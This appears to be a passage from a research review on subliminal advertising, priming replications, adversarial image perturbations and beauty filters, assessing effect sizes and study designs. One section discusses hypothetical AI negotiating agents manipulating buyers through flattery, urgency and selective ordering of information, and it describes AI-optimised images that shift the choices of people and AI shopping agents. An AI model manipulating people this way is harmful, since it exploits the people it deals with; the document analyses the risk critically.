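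Neither tape had its claimed effect. Memory and self-esteem scores both rose whichever tape people used. The researchers attributed this to a general placebo effect, though some of it may have been practice at the tests. Yet more than a third of the participants believed they had improved in the way the label promised. Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says* covered similar research at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where the tapes had no effect on 14 tests. People with "self-esteem" tapes were still almost three times as likely as people with "memory" tapes to say that their self-esteem had improved. These listeners reported an influence that did not exist, whereas evaluators usually worry that people will overlook one.

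Greenwald later found an easily reproduced effect of hidden words, though it is far from persuasion. According to the University of Washington press release *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996), the hidden word must come no more than a tenth of a second before the word that people respond to, and they must respond quickly. A shopper who takes a minute to choose a drink is well outside that window. The limit may not be absolute, because *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues, 2013) found that hidden logos of familiar brands still affected responses after five seconds.

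### The average effect on what people buy

*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) averaged the effect sizes from experiments that measured some kind of choice, such as which brand people picked or said they would buy, and gave more weight to the more precise results. It included 23 effects from nine articles, but not Vicary's study, which lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect size. The average Cohen's d was 0.0045, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.07, so hidden advertising made practically no difference.

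People usually quote a different figure from the same article, a correlation of r = 0.059. The 23 effects varied more than chance would explain, and Trappey traced this to two results from a 1987 experiment by Gable and colleagues, who had hidden sexual images in advertisements. In both, people liked the advertisement less with the hidden image (d = −0.31 and −0.41). Trappey dropped these two results, and the average rose to d = 0.117, or r = 0.059. That is about the size of the retouching effect in the hiring example, and a single experiment would need more than 2,000 people to detect it reliably. Trappey equates it to a rise in success rate from 47% to 53%, and calls the effect on choice negligible.

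Even this small figure, an r of 0.059, deserves less trust than it gets. Trappey removed the two negative results but kept two positive ones (0.09 and 0.22) from the same experiment, which is hard to defend. The analysis also seems to count the same people several times, since one study contributes ten effects with 106 participants each. This would make the true uncertainty larger than the confidence intervals suggest. Trappey's list of effects also seems to contain a mistake that may have lowered the average. A result for a Chivas Regal advertisement has a d of −0.29 but is marked as significant support for subliminal advertising, and both can't be right. If the minus sign is the mistake, the average becomes about 0.06 for all 23 effects and about 0.2 without the two that Trappey dropped. None of these numbers would make subliminal advertising a powerful tool.

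### Thirsty people and tired people

An average near zero could hide a real effect on a few people. A flashed drink brand, for instance, might influence only those who are thirsty. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna reported three experiments along these lines in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*. In one, hidden words related to thirst made a drink advertisement more persuasive, but only to thirsty people.

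Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, then tested subliminal persuasion with a real brand. Participants did a visual detection task while the screen flashed either "Lipton Ice" or the meaningless string "Npeic Tol" 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each. Afterwards they made a hypothetical choice between Lipton Ice and a mineral water and rated how much they wanted each. In the first experiment the researchers asked participants how thirsty they were, and in the second they made half the participants thirsty with a salty sweet. In both experiments the hidden brand name increased choices of Lipton Ice only among thirsty participants.

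The main weakness was the awareness check, in which Karremans and colleagues asked a separate group to report the hidden word. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009) point out in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* that some people can detect words flashed for even less than 23 milliseconds. They ran their own version of the experiment, replacing thirst with tiredness and drinks with glucose pills. Sixty-four students played a computer game in which a logo for an invented glucose brand flashed for 10 milliseconds, 24 times in each two-minute round. Between rounds they could eat pills from two bowls, one with that logo and one with a different invented logo. Half the students were shown one logo in the game and half the other, so a general preference for one design could not explain the result.

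The tired students ate more pills from the bowl with the flashed logo than from the other bowl. Tiredness had a correlation of 0.34 with this difference among the 61 students analyzed, but with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.55. The awareness check was better than most. Each student made 50 forced choices between the two logos, about 3,000 in total, and the group scored no better than chance. Bermeitinger and colleagues also measured what people actually ate. But they didn't assign anyone to be tired, and tired students may differ from rested ones in other ways.

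Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues, including Karremans and Stroebe, repeated the effect on thirsty people and tested whether a warning could prevent it. In their first study, which Jarrett (2013) describes in *Given a warning, we can shield ourselves from subliminal messages*, they flashed "7-Up" or "Nestea" at 173 students for 17 milliseconds. Thirsty students leaned towards the flashed brand in a hypothetical choice, unless the researchers had warned them about subliminal messages. In a second study, which the team reports in *Warning* (2013), a warning after the flashes worked as well as one before. This suggests that the warning affected students' choices rather than how they took in the hidden word. The warning may also have led some students to guess the study's purpose and avoid the brand that came to mind, so the results aren't strong evidence that labels protect people in ordinary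 life.

Other studies suggest tighter limits on the effect. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found it in thirsty people in two studies, one in a simulated shop. In a third study, the effect disappeared when they put 15 minutes between the hidden brand name and the choice. Few advertisers can reach people less than 15 minutes before they buy. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, flashed the name of the energy drink and found a small average increase in preference for it, but none among people who scored low on sensation seeking.

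The closest thing to an independent replication is a conference poster, Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* The first experiment, with 230 people, found some hints that a hidden brand name affected their choices. Huestegge's team then ran a second experiment with 146 people, whom they had made as thirsty as they could, and found no effect. If that experiment had two equal groups, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was 0.46 or more. The null result makes a large effect on thirsty people unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

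The necessary condition keeps changing, from thirst to tiredness to a taste for excitement, which is a little suspicious. All of these could matter, but each new condition is also another chance to find an effect by luck.

### Old age and walking speed

A related dispute concerns words that people could see. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences, and for half of the students, several of the words related to old age. When the researchers timed the students walking down a corridor afterwards, that half walked more slowly. The students were unaware only of the words' supposed effect on their walking, so the study did not test hidden stimuli, though people often cite it as if it did.

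The two experiments had 30 students each, and the effects were very large. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on a blog about the credibility of psychology, puts them at d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. The small samples partly explain this. With 15 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.75. If journals publish only significant results, every published effect from studies of this size will be at least that large, even when the true effect is small or zero.

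Doyen and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding in 2012 with more people and automatic timing, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect that the old-age words would slow people down and others to expect the opposite. The words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected them to. Bargh replied that the original experimenters had not known which students saw which words. If so, expectations are a less likely explanation of the 1996 result, but this does not explain why Doyen's first experiment found no effect. Bargh also suggested that Doyen's team had used so many old-age words that participants noticed the theme. Some participants could name the theme when the researchers pressed them, but nearly all denied seeing any connection with their walking.

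Others had found weak results before Doyen's team. As Replication Index recounts, Dijksterhuis and colleagues found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29 in 1998, neither of them significant. Their article focused mainly on the finding that people who also made a judgement about the Dutch Queen Mother walked faster. Later studies reported that priming worked for self-conscious people, or depended on a rule for when to stop working on a puzzle. Journals published the results as discoveries about when priming works, although most of the studies had failed to find a clear difference between people who saw the old-age words and people who didn't. The search for subliminal effects in particular kinds of people, such as those who are thirsty or tired, could go wrong in the same way.

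### What the meta-analyses of priming found

Replication Index pooled the 15 tests of old-age priming available by 2012 and corrected for publication bias with a selection model. This model assumes that nonsignificant results are less likely to be published, estimates how much less likely from the pattern of published results, and gives more weight to the kinds of results that seem to be missing. The corrected effect was d = 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. Even if the true effect were 0.42, two studies the size of Bargh's would both reach significance only about 4% of the time.

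Larger meta-analyses covering many kinds of priming report more favourable results. *On Priming Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues) combined 352 effects from 133 studies that used words linked to actions or goals as primes. It found an average d of about 0.33 to 0.35 and concluded that publication bias had inflated this average very little. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 862 effects from 351 studies and reported a moderate effect.

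Most replications of priming studies, however, have failed. Replication Index notes that the preregistered studies (those whose researchers published their plans in advance) in the meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues had an average effect of just 0.02. The blog's author is hardly neutral, having tried and failed to publish a critique of that meta-analysis in psychology journals, as Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) explains. But other researchers have found similar results. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. The effect was smaller than in the original in 94% of them, and only 12 were significant. All 12 were among the 18 replications that had an original author on the team, and none of the other 52 succeeded. Perhaps the original authors know how to run these experiments properly, but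 they also have the most to gain from a success. An effect that only its discoverers can produce would also be of little use to a company.

The *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* pooled results from many laboratories that followed the same plan. Participants unscrambled sentences, either 20% or 80% of which described hostile behaviour, and then rated a character in a story. Those given more hostile sentences rated the character 0.08 scale points more hostile, which was barely statistically significant, but rated the character's behaviour 0.08 points less hostile, which was not significant. Other studies have openly displayed a photograph of an athlete winning a race to try to improve people's performance at work. A 2021 meta-analysis reported a positive effect overall, but Shanks and Vadillo (2021) argue in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*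 that the studies were too small and too selectively published.

The replications deserve more weight than the large averages. To correct an average for publication bias, researchers have to guess how many failed studies were never published, and the guess can be badly wrong. When researchers announce a replication in advance, a failure is much harder to leave unreported.

### Is ordinary persuasion the greater risk?

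In August 2026, Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* applied this history to AI. The post criticises an article by Smolinski and colleagues on the ethics of AI agents that negotiate for people. The article warned that such agents could exploit unconscious priming, and cited Bargh's 1996 study without mentioning that it failed to replicate. Replication Index points to that failure and to the r of 0.059 for subliminal advertising, then questions why an AI agent would need hidden messages. An agent can openly flatter a buyer, build trust, create a sense of urgency, and learn which arguments appeal to that person. People who know that Apple is selling them an image still pay extra for it. On this view, warnings about subliminal AI distract from open persuasion, which is a more likely danger.

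The argument about hidden stimuli is convincing. The main reservation is that people chose the messages in these experiments by hand, and AI might find more effective ones by testing many more. It is plausible that ordinary persuasion is the greater risk, but the post doesn't measure how well AI persuades people openly, so it compares the small effect of hidden stimuli with an unknown effect of open persuasion.

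The argument is much weaker when people can see something but don't notice that it was altered. A word that flashes for 17 milliseconds probably has little effect because people take in so little of it, whereas a recruiter can study a retouched photograph in detail without noticing the retouching. Some of the tactics that Replication Index counts as open persuasion work the same way, such as its example of an AI agent that emphasises some information over other information. A buyer can read the agent's whole offer without noticing that it put the warranty first and the repair costs last, or knowing that another buyer got them in the opposite order.

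Bargh's experiment is a closer comparison, because the students saw the words but did not notice their supposed influence. Its failure to replicate is a good reason not to assume that a visible cue affects people just because the theory sounds right. But the words about old age had to make students think of old people, and that thought then had to change how fast they walked. Retouching changes the face that the recruiter is looking at, so its effect would be much more direct if good looks affect judgements of competence.

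Gable and colleagues ran the older experiment that most resembles photo retouching. People saw an ordinary advertisement but not the sexual image hidden in it. The results for the four products ranged from −0.41 to 0.22, so the hidden images had no consistent effect. Unlike those images, the features that a retouching app changes are visible to everyone.

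## Can barely visible image changes bias choices?

Very small changes to an image can bias people's choices, even when people can look as long as they like. The effect is very small, and the best evidence for it comes from odd questions, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat. With the faintest changes in the main experiments, about 52% of answers went in the direction the changes were designed to produce, compared with 50% by chance.

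### How software computes the change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a machine classifier give a chosen wrong answer. The classifier reads the image as a long list of numbers, which are the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. It then gives a probability for each thing the image might show. Suppose someone wants it to see a cat in a picture of an omelette. For every number in the list, software can calculate whether a slight increase would make "cat" more or less probable, and how strongly. Together these answers form the gradient. The software nudges every number in the direction that favours "cat", recalculates the gradient, and repeats:

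new image = clip(old image + α × sign(gradient of log P(cat)))

Here α is the size of the step, and "sign" keeps only the direction, up or down. "Clip" pulls back any number that has moved more than a fixed limit, ε (epsilon), from its original value. If ε is 2, a red value that starts at 120 stays between 118 and 122.

Such a small change can alter the classifier's answer because the changes to individual values all push the same way. An image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. As a simplified example, suppose that moving any one of them by one level changes the log odds of "cat" by only 0.00002. Moving each by 2 levels in the direction that favours "cat" then adds 196,608 × 2 × 0.00002 ≈ 7.9 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2,600. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about 2.6 to 1, making "cat" the most likely answer. Random noise of the same size would mostly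 cancel out and typically change the odds by about 2%.

### A glimpse of a dog

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations that fooled ten classifiers at once, hoping that whatever fools many different machines might also fool people. They showed 38 people a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut short further processing. People then chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. Elsayed's team made the perturbations strong, with an ε of 32, so that people could notice them.

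Any noise can make a glimpsed picture harder to recognise, so the experiment needed a matched control. Elsayed's team flipped each perturbation upside down and added it to the same picture. The flipped version has the same strength and texture, but its details no longer line up with those of the picture. It changed the answers of two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). They present this as their Experiment 1, but the data are from 2018, so the result is not an independent replication.

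The flipped control does not rule out another explanation. A perturbation aimed at a dog's face may simply cover the features that identify it as a dog, while the flipped version falls on a less important part of the image. Veerabadran and colleagues found some sign of this when they gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was still higher with the original perturbations (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%).

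Elsayed's team addressed this objection well by including trials in which neither available answer was right. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. Covering up parts of an aeroplane should not favour dogs over cats, yet people chose the intended animal more often than chance. The same happened with spiders and snakes, and with broccoli and cabbage. However, these perturbations were even stronger, with an ε of 40.

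### Two nearly identical omelettes

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with much weaker perturbations. People saw two versions of one picture side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The perturbation strength ranged from ε = 2 to ε = 16, and each experiment had about 390 participants.

In Experiment 2, the question was about something the picture actually showed. People saw two versions of a cat picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other away from it. They chose the version the classifiers judged more cat-like more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points. The question is natural, but the perturbation might have worked just by making one cat sharper and the other blurrier.

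Experiment 3 used pictures of something other than a cat, such as an omelette. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom, so this is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down. The bias was 5 to 7 points. A perturbation can still stand out more when it lines up with the picture, and in a separate check people found the unflipped versions more distorted. Veerabadran's team found no sign that this explained the choices, but the difference is still a concern because the versions were supposed to be matched.

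Experiment 4 better controls for the possibility that people simply pick the more distorted picture. One version of the image had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had one towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always picks the more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions and be right half the time on average. People changed their answers with the question, and the bias was again 5 to 7 points.

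These ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four strengths. The bias grew with ε in all three experiments, as expected if the perturbation caused it. A quirk of the pictures or the wording would not obviously make the bias larger at an ε of 16 than at 2. But stronger perturbations are also easier to see, so the growth does not show whether people noticed them.

### Why ordinary viewing hides the effect

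People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even at an ε of 16. In a perturbed picture of an omelette, the omelette is by far the strongest signal, so it determines their answer despite the faint trace of cat. When people compare two versions side by side, the omelette is the same in both and doesn't help them choose. Only the perturbation differs, so even a very weak effect can influence their choice.

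The bell curve used for d′ can show how much this matters. At an ε of 2 in Experiment 4, 52% of choices went the intended way, which corresponds to:

d′ = √2 × z(0.52) ≈ 0.07

If a picture's evidence for "omelette" is 3 standard deviations clear of the point where people would start to say "cat", they will make a mistake about 0.13% of the time. A perturbation that moves the evidence 0.07 standard deviations toward "cat" raises this to about 0.17%, or roughly one extra mistake in 3,000 viewings. The same perturbation moves a finely balanced choice by 2 percentage points. Elsayed's brief exposures made an easy judgement hard, so that a small perturbation could have a larger effect.

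A classifier not used to compute the perturbations chose the intended version 85.3% of the time at the same strength. People are therefore far less sensitive to these changes than machines are, although people's choices shift in the same direction.

Veerabadran and colleagues report a Cohen's d of about 0.2 at this strength. This makes the effect look larger than it is because, as with reaction times in priming experiments, averaging each person's answers removes much of the noise. Each person gave 96 answers, or about 24 at each strength if these were evenly divided. A single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the equivalent effect size for one answer is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. An evaluator would need about 4,900 answers from one person to tell a score of 52% from guessing. The experiment could detect the effect because it pooled over 9,000 answers from many people.

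### Did people see the perturbations?

The article by Veerabadran's team describes no awareness check, so it cannot establish that the influence went unnoticed. The side-by-side design makes noticing more likely, because people were comparing two pictures and looking for any difference. Someone who notices a faint curve in one omelette and thinks it looks a bit like an ear has consciously used the perturbation to answer.

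Other studies give a rough idea of which perturbations people can see. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested strengths from 1 to 8 and found that people almost always missed the weakest perturbations but detected stronger ones fairly consistently. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), a study of noise that protects photographs of faces from AI image generators, people judged correctly 35% of the time at a strength of 4, 61% at 8 and 88% at 16. If there were two possible answers, 35% is worse than guessing, perhaps because people tended to assume photographs were untouched. Visibility also depends on the picture and on how the software computed the perturbation.

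It is therefore plausible that most people missed the perturbations at an ε of 2 and that many saw them at 16. The biases were larger at the strengths that people were more likely to see. At an ε of 2, ruling out detection as weak as the bias itself (a d′ of 0.07) would take about twice as many trials as in the retouching example.

### Educated guesses

People can also appear to agree with a machine because of how agreement is counted. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone reported that people could often guess what classifiers saw in images that look meaningless. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much less agreement than the reported figures suggested. In two of the experiments, people chose from 48 labels, and about 90% of participants counted as agreeing with the machine. But a participant could count as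 agreeing by matching the machine on just 2 of 48 images, and by this method people guessing at random would show about 45% agreement. On average, participants matched the machine on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance.

Dujmović's team then tested how much people's agreement with a classifier depended on the other labels offered. The classifier was more than 99% sure that one image, a glowing orange curve, was a volcano. "Volcano" is a sensible guess if the other labels are random objects, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead, all of which can contain a glowing orange curve. Over ten such images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5% with competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. In another experiment, with images that resembled television static, agreement was no better than chance.

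These images were abstract patterns and static that software generated from scratch to fool classifiers. Because they weren't faintly perturbed photographs, the result doesn't refute Veerabadran and colleagues, whose participants always compared two versions of an ordinary photograph. Dujmović's team accepts that Elsayed found a real but small effect.

The criticism exposes a gap in Experiment 4. Each of its four target pairs set an animal against an object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. People might have picked up only a hint of fur or curves for the animal and straight edges for the object. A harder test would set cat against dog. Elsayed's team used similar targets, but only with strong perturbations and brief exposures. At low strengths, the evidence supports a nudge towards "animal" better than a nudge towards "cat".

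### Stronger changes and better models

Larger changes can have much larger effects. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) altered photographs of human faces so that people would take them for monkeys. The best method used a model of 22 face-responsive neurons in a macaque's brain. Software changed each human face until the model predicted the response that a monkey's face would produce. At the highest strength, where the typical change was about 28 levels per pixel value, people called about 64% of the altered faces monkeys. They had at least a second to look at each one. None of the controls, which included flipped versions of the changes, blurring and random noise, exceeded about 14%.

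In Yuan's experiment, perturbations computed from ordinary classifiers had almost no effect on people's judgments, even at the highest strength. This fits the findings of Veerabadran's team, because Yuan's participants judged one face at a time and the original face largely determined their judgments.

How much a perturbation affects people depends heavily on the model used to make it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images until the classifier resists small perturbations. To fool such a classifier, software has to add features that look more meaningful to people. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. They picked the animal that the perturbation was meant to suggest 60% of the time,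 compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations made with an ordinary classifier did not steer people toward the intended animal. Gaziv's team calls its perturbations small because random noise of the same size barely affects recognition. But the typical change was about 20 levels per number, ten times the smallest that Veerabadran's team used, and probably easy to see.

Veerabadran and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in a fifth experiment, which directly compared perturbations from two types of classifier at an ε of 16. People preferred those from the type that relies more on shape, by 10 to 13 points above chance. These perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. If more human-like models produce more effective perturbations, the 2-point effect from 2023 may understate what current software could do.

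Classifiers with adversarial training still do not categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four such classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people which was right. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because whenever a person agreed with one classifier they disagreed with the other, so it is more informative that none of the four stood out, and that the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Another 17 classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Gaziv's method can therefore find images that sway people without modelling human vision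 accurately.

Software can also adapt images to particular people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 18 people each classify about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits, and trained a separate model on each person's answers. They then generated new digits that one person should read as, say, a 3 and another as a 5. When two people did split between the intended digits, they split in the predicted direction about 12% more often than with images that were not personalised. The digits were openly ambiguous, not secretly altered versions of clear ones, but the result suggests that an average effect may understate what a personalised image can do.

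### From cats to purchases

Deciding which picture looks more like a cat is a perceptual choice with no consequences. Elsayed's team speculated that someone could make a politician's photograph look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy to affect an election. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still described whether such changes affect judgments of trustworthiness as an open question. Neither team measured attitudes, purchases or votes.

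For a faint perturbation to change a vote, software would need a model of what makes a face look trustworthy to people, and the perturbation would have to work on someone who sees a single photograph, without a nearly identical one beside it. The change in impression would also have to outweigh party, policies and everything else the voter knows. Veerabadran's team points out that automated perturbations could reach huge numbers of people, so a weak effect might still add up. That is true of voters or shoppers who are almost exactly undecided, but the 2-point bias came from a task designed to make everyone undecided.

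Research on persuasive images also often fails to measure behaviour. *PVP* (2025), a dataset for training AI to match images to viewers' personalities, records how persuasive people said the images were, but not what they did afterwards.

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) tested choices closer to real decisions, using images of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An AI image editor changed features such as lighting, background and framing while keeping the product or person recognisably the same. AI judges compared the versions, and the software used their feedback to write instructions for the next round of edits. The study aimed to find out what sways AI agents that shop or screen candidates, but the edited images also significantly shifted the choices of 154 people in online experiments.

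These edits are easy to see when the two versions are side by side, but a shopper normally sees only one, like the recruiter with the retouched photograph. A seller can influence people much more easily by changing the lighting in a hotel photograph than by changing each pixel's values by 2 levels, and the effect of the lighting does not depend on anyone's eyesight.

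## Do beauty filters change how people are judged?

Strong beauty filters change how strangers judge a face. In the largest experiment, raters judged people to be more attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy when their photographs were filtered. Light retouching, like that of the job applicant's photograph, had no detectable effect in a hiring experiment, though the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Much less research has tested whether viewers noticed the editing, and in some studies they probably did.

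### The attractiveness halo effect

The attractiveness halo effect is the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good traits, such as intelligence or trustworthiness. In a 1972 paper called *What Is Beautiful Is Good*, Dion, Berscheid and Walster showed students yearbook photographs of people whom other judges had rated attractive, average or unattractive. The students expected the attractive people to have more desirable personalities, better jobs and happier marriages.

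Later research went beyond photographs of strangers. *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000) combined this research in 11 meta-analyses. It found that people agree about who is attractive, even across cultures, and that people judge and treat attractive people better even when they know them.

People's favourable assumptions about attractive people are partly accurate. Langlois and colleagues also found that attractive people show more positive behaviours and traits, perhaps partly because others treat them better. Among adults, though, attractiveness is almost unrelated to intelligence. One earlier review that Langlois and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.04, and another found a Cohen's d of 0.24, which fell to 0.02 once the reviewers removed certain studies.

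Experiments that compare attractive people with unattractive people can't fully separate the halo effect from real differences like these. Filters solve this problem because they change only the photograph. If raters judge an applicant to be more intelligent in the edited version, they must be responding to the edit.

### One face, two versions

In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied a beauty filter from a popular selfie app to portraits of 462 people, all with neutral expressions, from two research collections. The filter smooths the skin and reshapes the eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. The researchers then recruited 2,748 people, mostly in the UK and the US, to rate ten faces each on 7-point scales. Five of the ten faces had the filter, and nobody saw both versions of the same face. Each picture received about 30 ratings, and the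 researchers used the median as its score.

The average attractiveness score rose from 3.57 to 5.01. Scores went up for 96% of the faces and down for none, and the least attractive faces gained the most.

To study the halo, Gulati's team fitted a straight line to each set of pictures, predicting a face's intelligence score from its attractiveness score. A line fitted this way always passes through the averages, so putting in the average attractiveness gives the average intelligence score:

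original faces: 3.18 + 0.30 × 3.57 = 4.25

filtered faces: 4.11 + 0.12 × 5.01 = 4.71

The filter therefore raised apparent intelligence by nearly half a point. The same calculation works for the other traits. The last column below shows the rise one would expect if the filter only made people more attractive. Each figure is the slope for the original faces (0.30 for intelligence) multiplied by the 1.44-point rise in attractiveness.

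| Trait | Original | Filtered | Rise | Rise expected from looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.25 | 4.71 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.05 | 4.35 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Sociability | 3.95 | 4.68 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Happiness | 3.47 | 4.22 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The filter raised ratings of intelligence and trustworthiness about as much as an equal difference in natural looks would predict. Ratings of sociability and happiness rose more than that, so the filter probably changed something besides attractiveness. For example, it made people look almost six years younger on average, and raters tended to see younger people as more sociable.

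### Why the halo levels off

Among the original faces, each extra point of attractiveness was associated with an intelligence score 0.30 points higher, compared with only 0.12 points among the filtered faces. Differences in attractiveness explained about 33% of the variation in intelligence scores before the filter and less than 4% after it.

Gulati and colleagues call this a saturation effect, meaning that becoming more attractive makes a plain person seem more intelligent but does little for someone who is already good-looking. They cite the 79 people who scored 5 or more for attractiveness without the filter. The filter made these people look even more attractive, but did not significantly raise their scores for intelligence or trustworthiness. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a real rise is more likely to miss significance among 79 faces than among the other 383.

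A better test uses only the original faces. The slope for intelligence was 77% lower among the more attractive half than among the less attractive half. The slopes for the other three traits were also at least 60% lower, so the halo seems to level off for all four traits, only somewhat more for intelligence.

Gulati's team suggests that filters could weaken the halo effect, since filtered faces differ less in attractiveness and the remaining differences have less effect on how people are judged. This would work only if nearly everyone used a filter. If half of all applicants use one, they are rated almost half a point more intelligent, while the other half gain nothing.

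The filter may also have raised men's apparent intelligence more than women's. Raters found women more attractive than men but less intelligent, and Gulati and colleagues report that the filter widened both gaps. They also conclude that men saw women as less intelligent with the filter than without it. This is doubtful because the analysis rescaled the ratings of original and filtered faces separately, and the researchers warn against comparing ratings across the two scales. The conclusion also fits poorly with the simple medians for apparent intelligence, which rose for both sexes, though somewhat more for men.

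Nobody told the raters that they were looking at filtered faces, as Gulati and Oliver confirm in a plain-language summary of the study, but that doesn't show that the raters failed to notice. They had a reasonable chance of noticing, because they saw heavily filtered faces mixed in with plain research portraits. The questionnaire included a question about how often they used filters themselves, but none about whether any of the faces looked edited.

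One question came close to checking whether raters noticed the filter. Raters scored how unusual each person was, meaning whether the person would stand out in a crowd. The filter raised this score by about 0.5 points for women and 0.1 for men. Some raters may have sensed that the women's faces looked artificial, but the higher scores could also reflect attractiveness, since very attractive people stand out in a crowd too. The experiment is strong evidence that undisclosed filters influence people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether raters noticed the influence.

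### Light retouching in a hiring experiment

The raters in that experiment saw only a face and were told to follow their gut feeling, whereas a recruiter also has a CV. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job, using profiles that combined a photograph with written qualifications. The experiment accompanied an audit which found that AI image generators tend to produce unusually attractive people.

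Everyone first rated the same four applicants, which let the researchers adjust for how harsh each participant was. Participants then rated another 20. Twelve of these were real people with unedited photographs, and everyone saw the same twelve. The other eight varied across three randomly assigned groups of about 190 participants. One group saw unedited photographs of eight real people, another saw the same photographs lightly retouched, and the third saw eight AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found highly attractive. The written qualifications were the same in all three groups.

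The retouching smoothed and brightened the skin without changing the shape of the face or the size of the eyes. To make it realistic, Alvero and colleagues matched it to the one-tap enhancement in Facetune, a popular photo-editing app. They ran that enhancement on 23 faces, which raised the faces' average score from an attractiveness-rating program by 0.127 points on a 5-point scale. They then adjusted their own retouching until it produced the same rise.

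Retouching made almost no difference to how participants judged applicants. Retouched applicants averaged 5.46 out of 7 for hireability, compared with 5.42 for unedited ones. Participants wanted to interview 82.7% of the retouched applicants and 82.5% of the unedited ones, and ratings of trustworthiness were just as close.

### Too subtle, or too few participants?

A result like this could mean that light retouching does nothing, or that it does something too small for 570 people to reveal. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.067 points for the difference in hireability. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect would have to be at least:

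(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.067 ≈ 0.19 points

The adjusted difference in ratings between retouched and unedited applicants was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval about −0.10 to 0.17), which rules out a large effect. But if retouching raised ratings by 0.1 points, as in the recruiter example, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in three.

The retouching raised attractiveness by 0.127 points on a 5-point scale, equivalent to about 0.19 points on a 7-point scale. Among Gulati's original faces, those rated one point more attractive were rated 0.30 points more intelligent on average. If hireability worked the same way, the retouching would raise it by 0.30 × 0.19 ≈ 0.06 points. An experiment would need about 2,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, over ten times as many as Alvero's team had.

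Even 0.06 may be too high, because the participants could also read the applicants' qualifications. The AI-generated faces scored 2.76 points higher for attractiveness than the real ones but raised hireability by only 0.16 points. At that rate, the retouching would add about 0.01 points, too little for any ordinary experiment to detect. This estimate may be too low, however, because participants may have rated the AI-generated applicants as less hireable for looking artificial.

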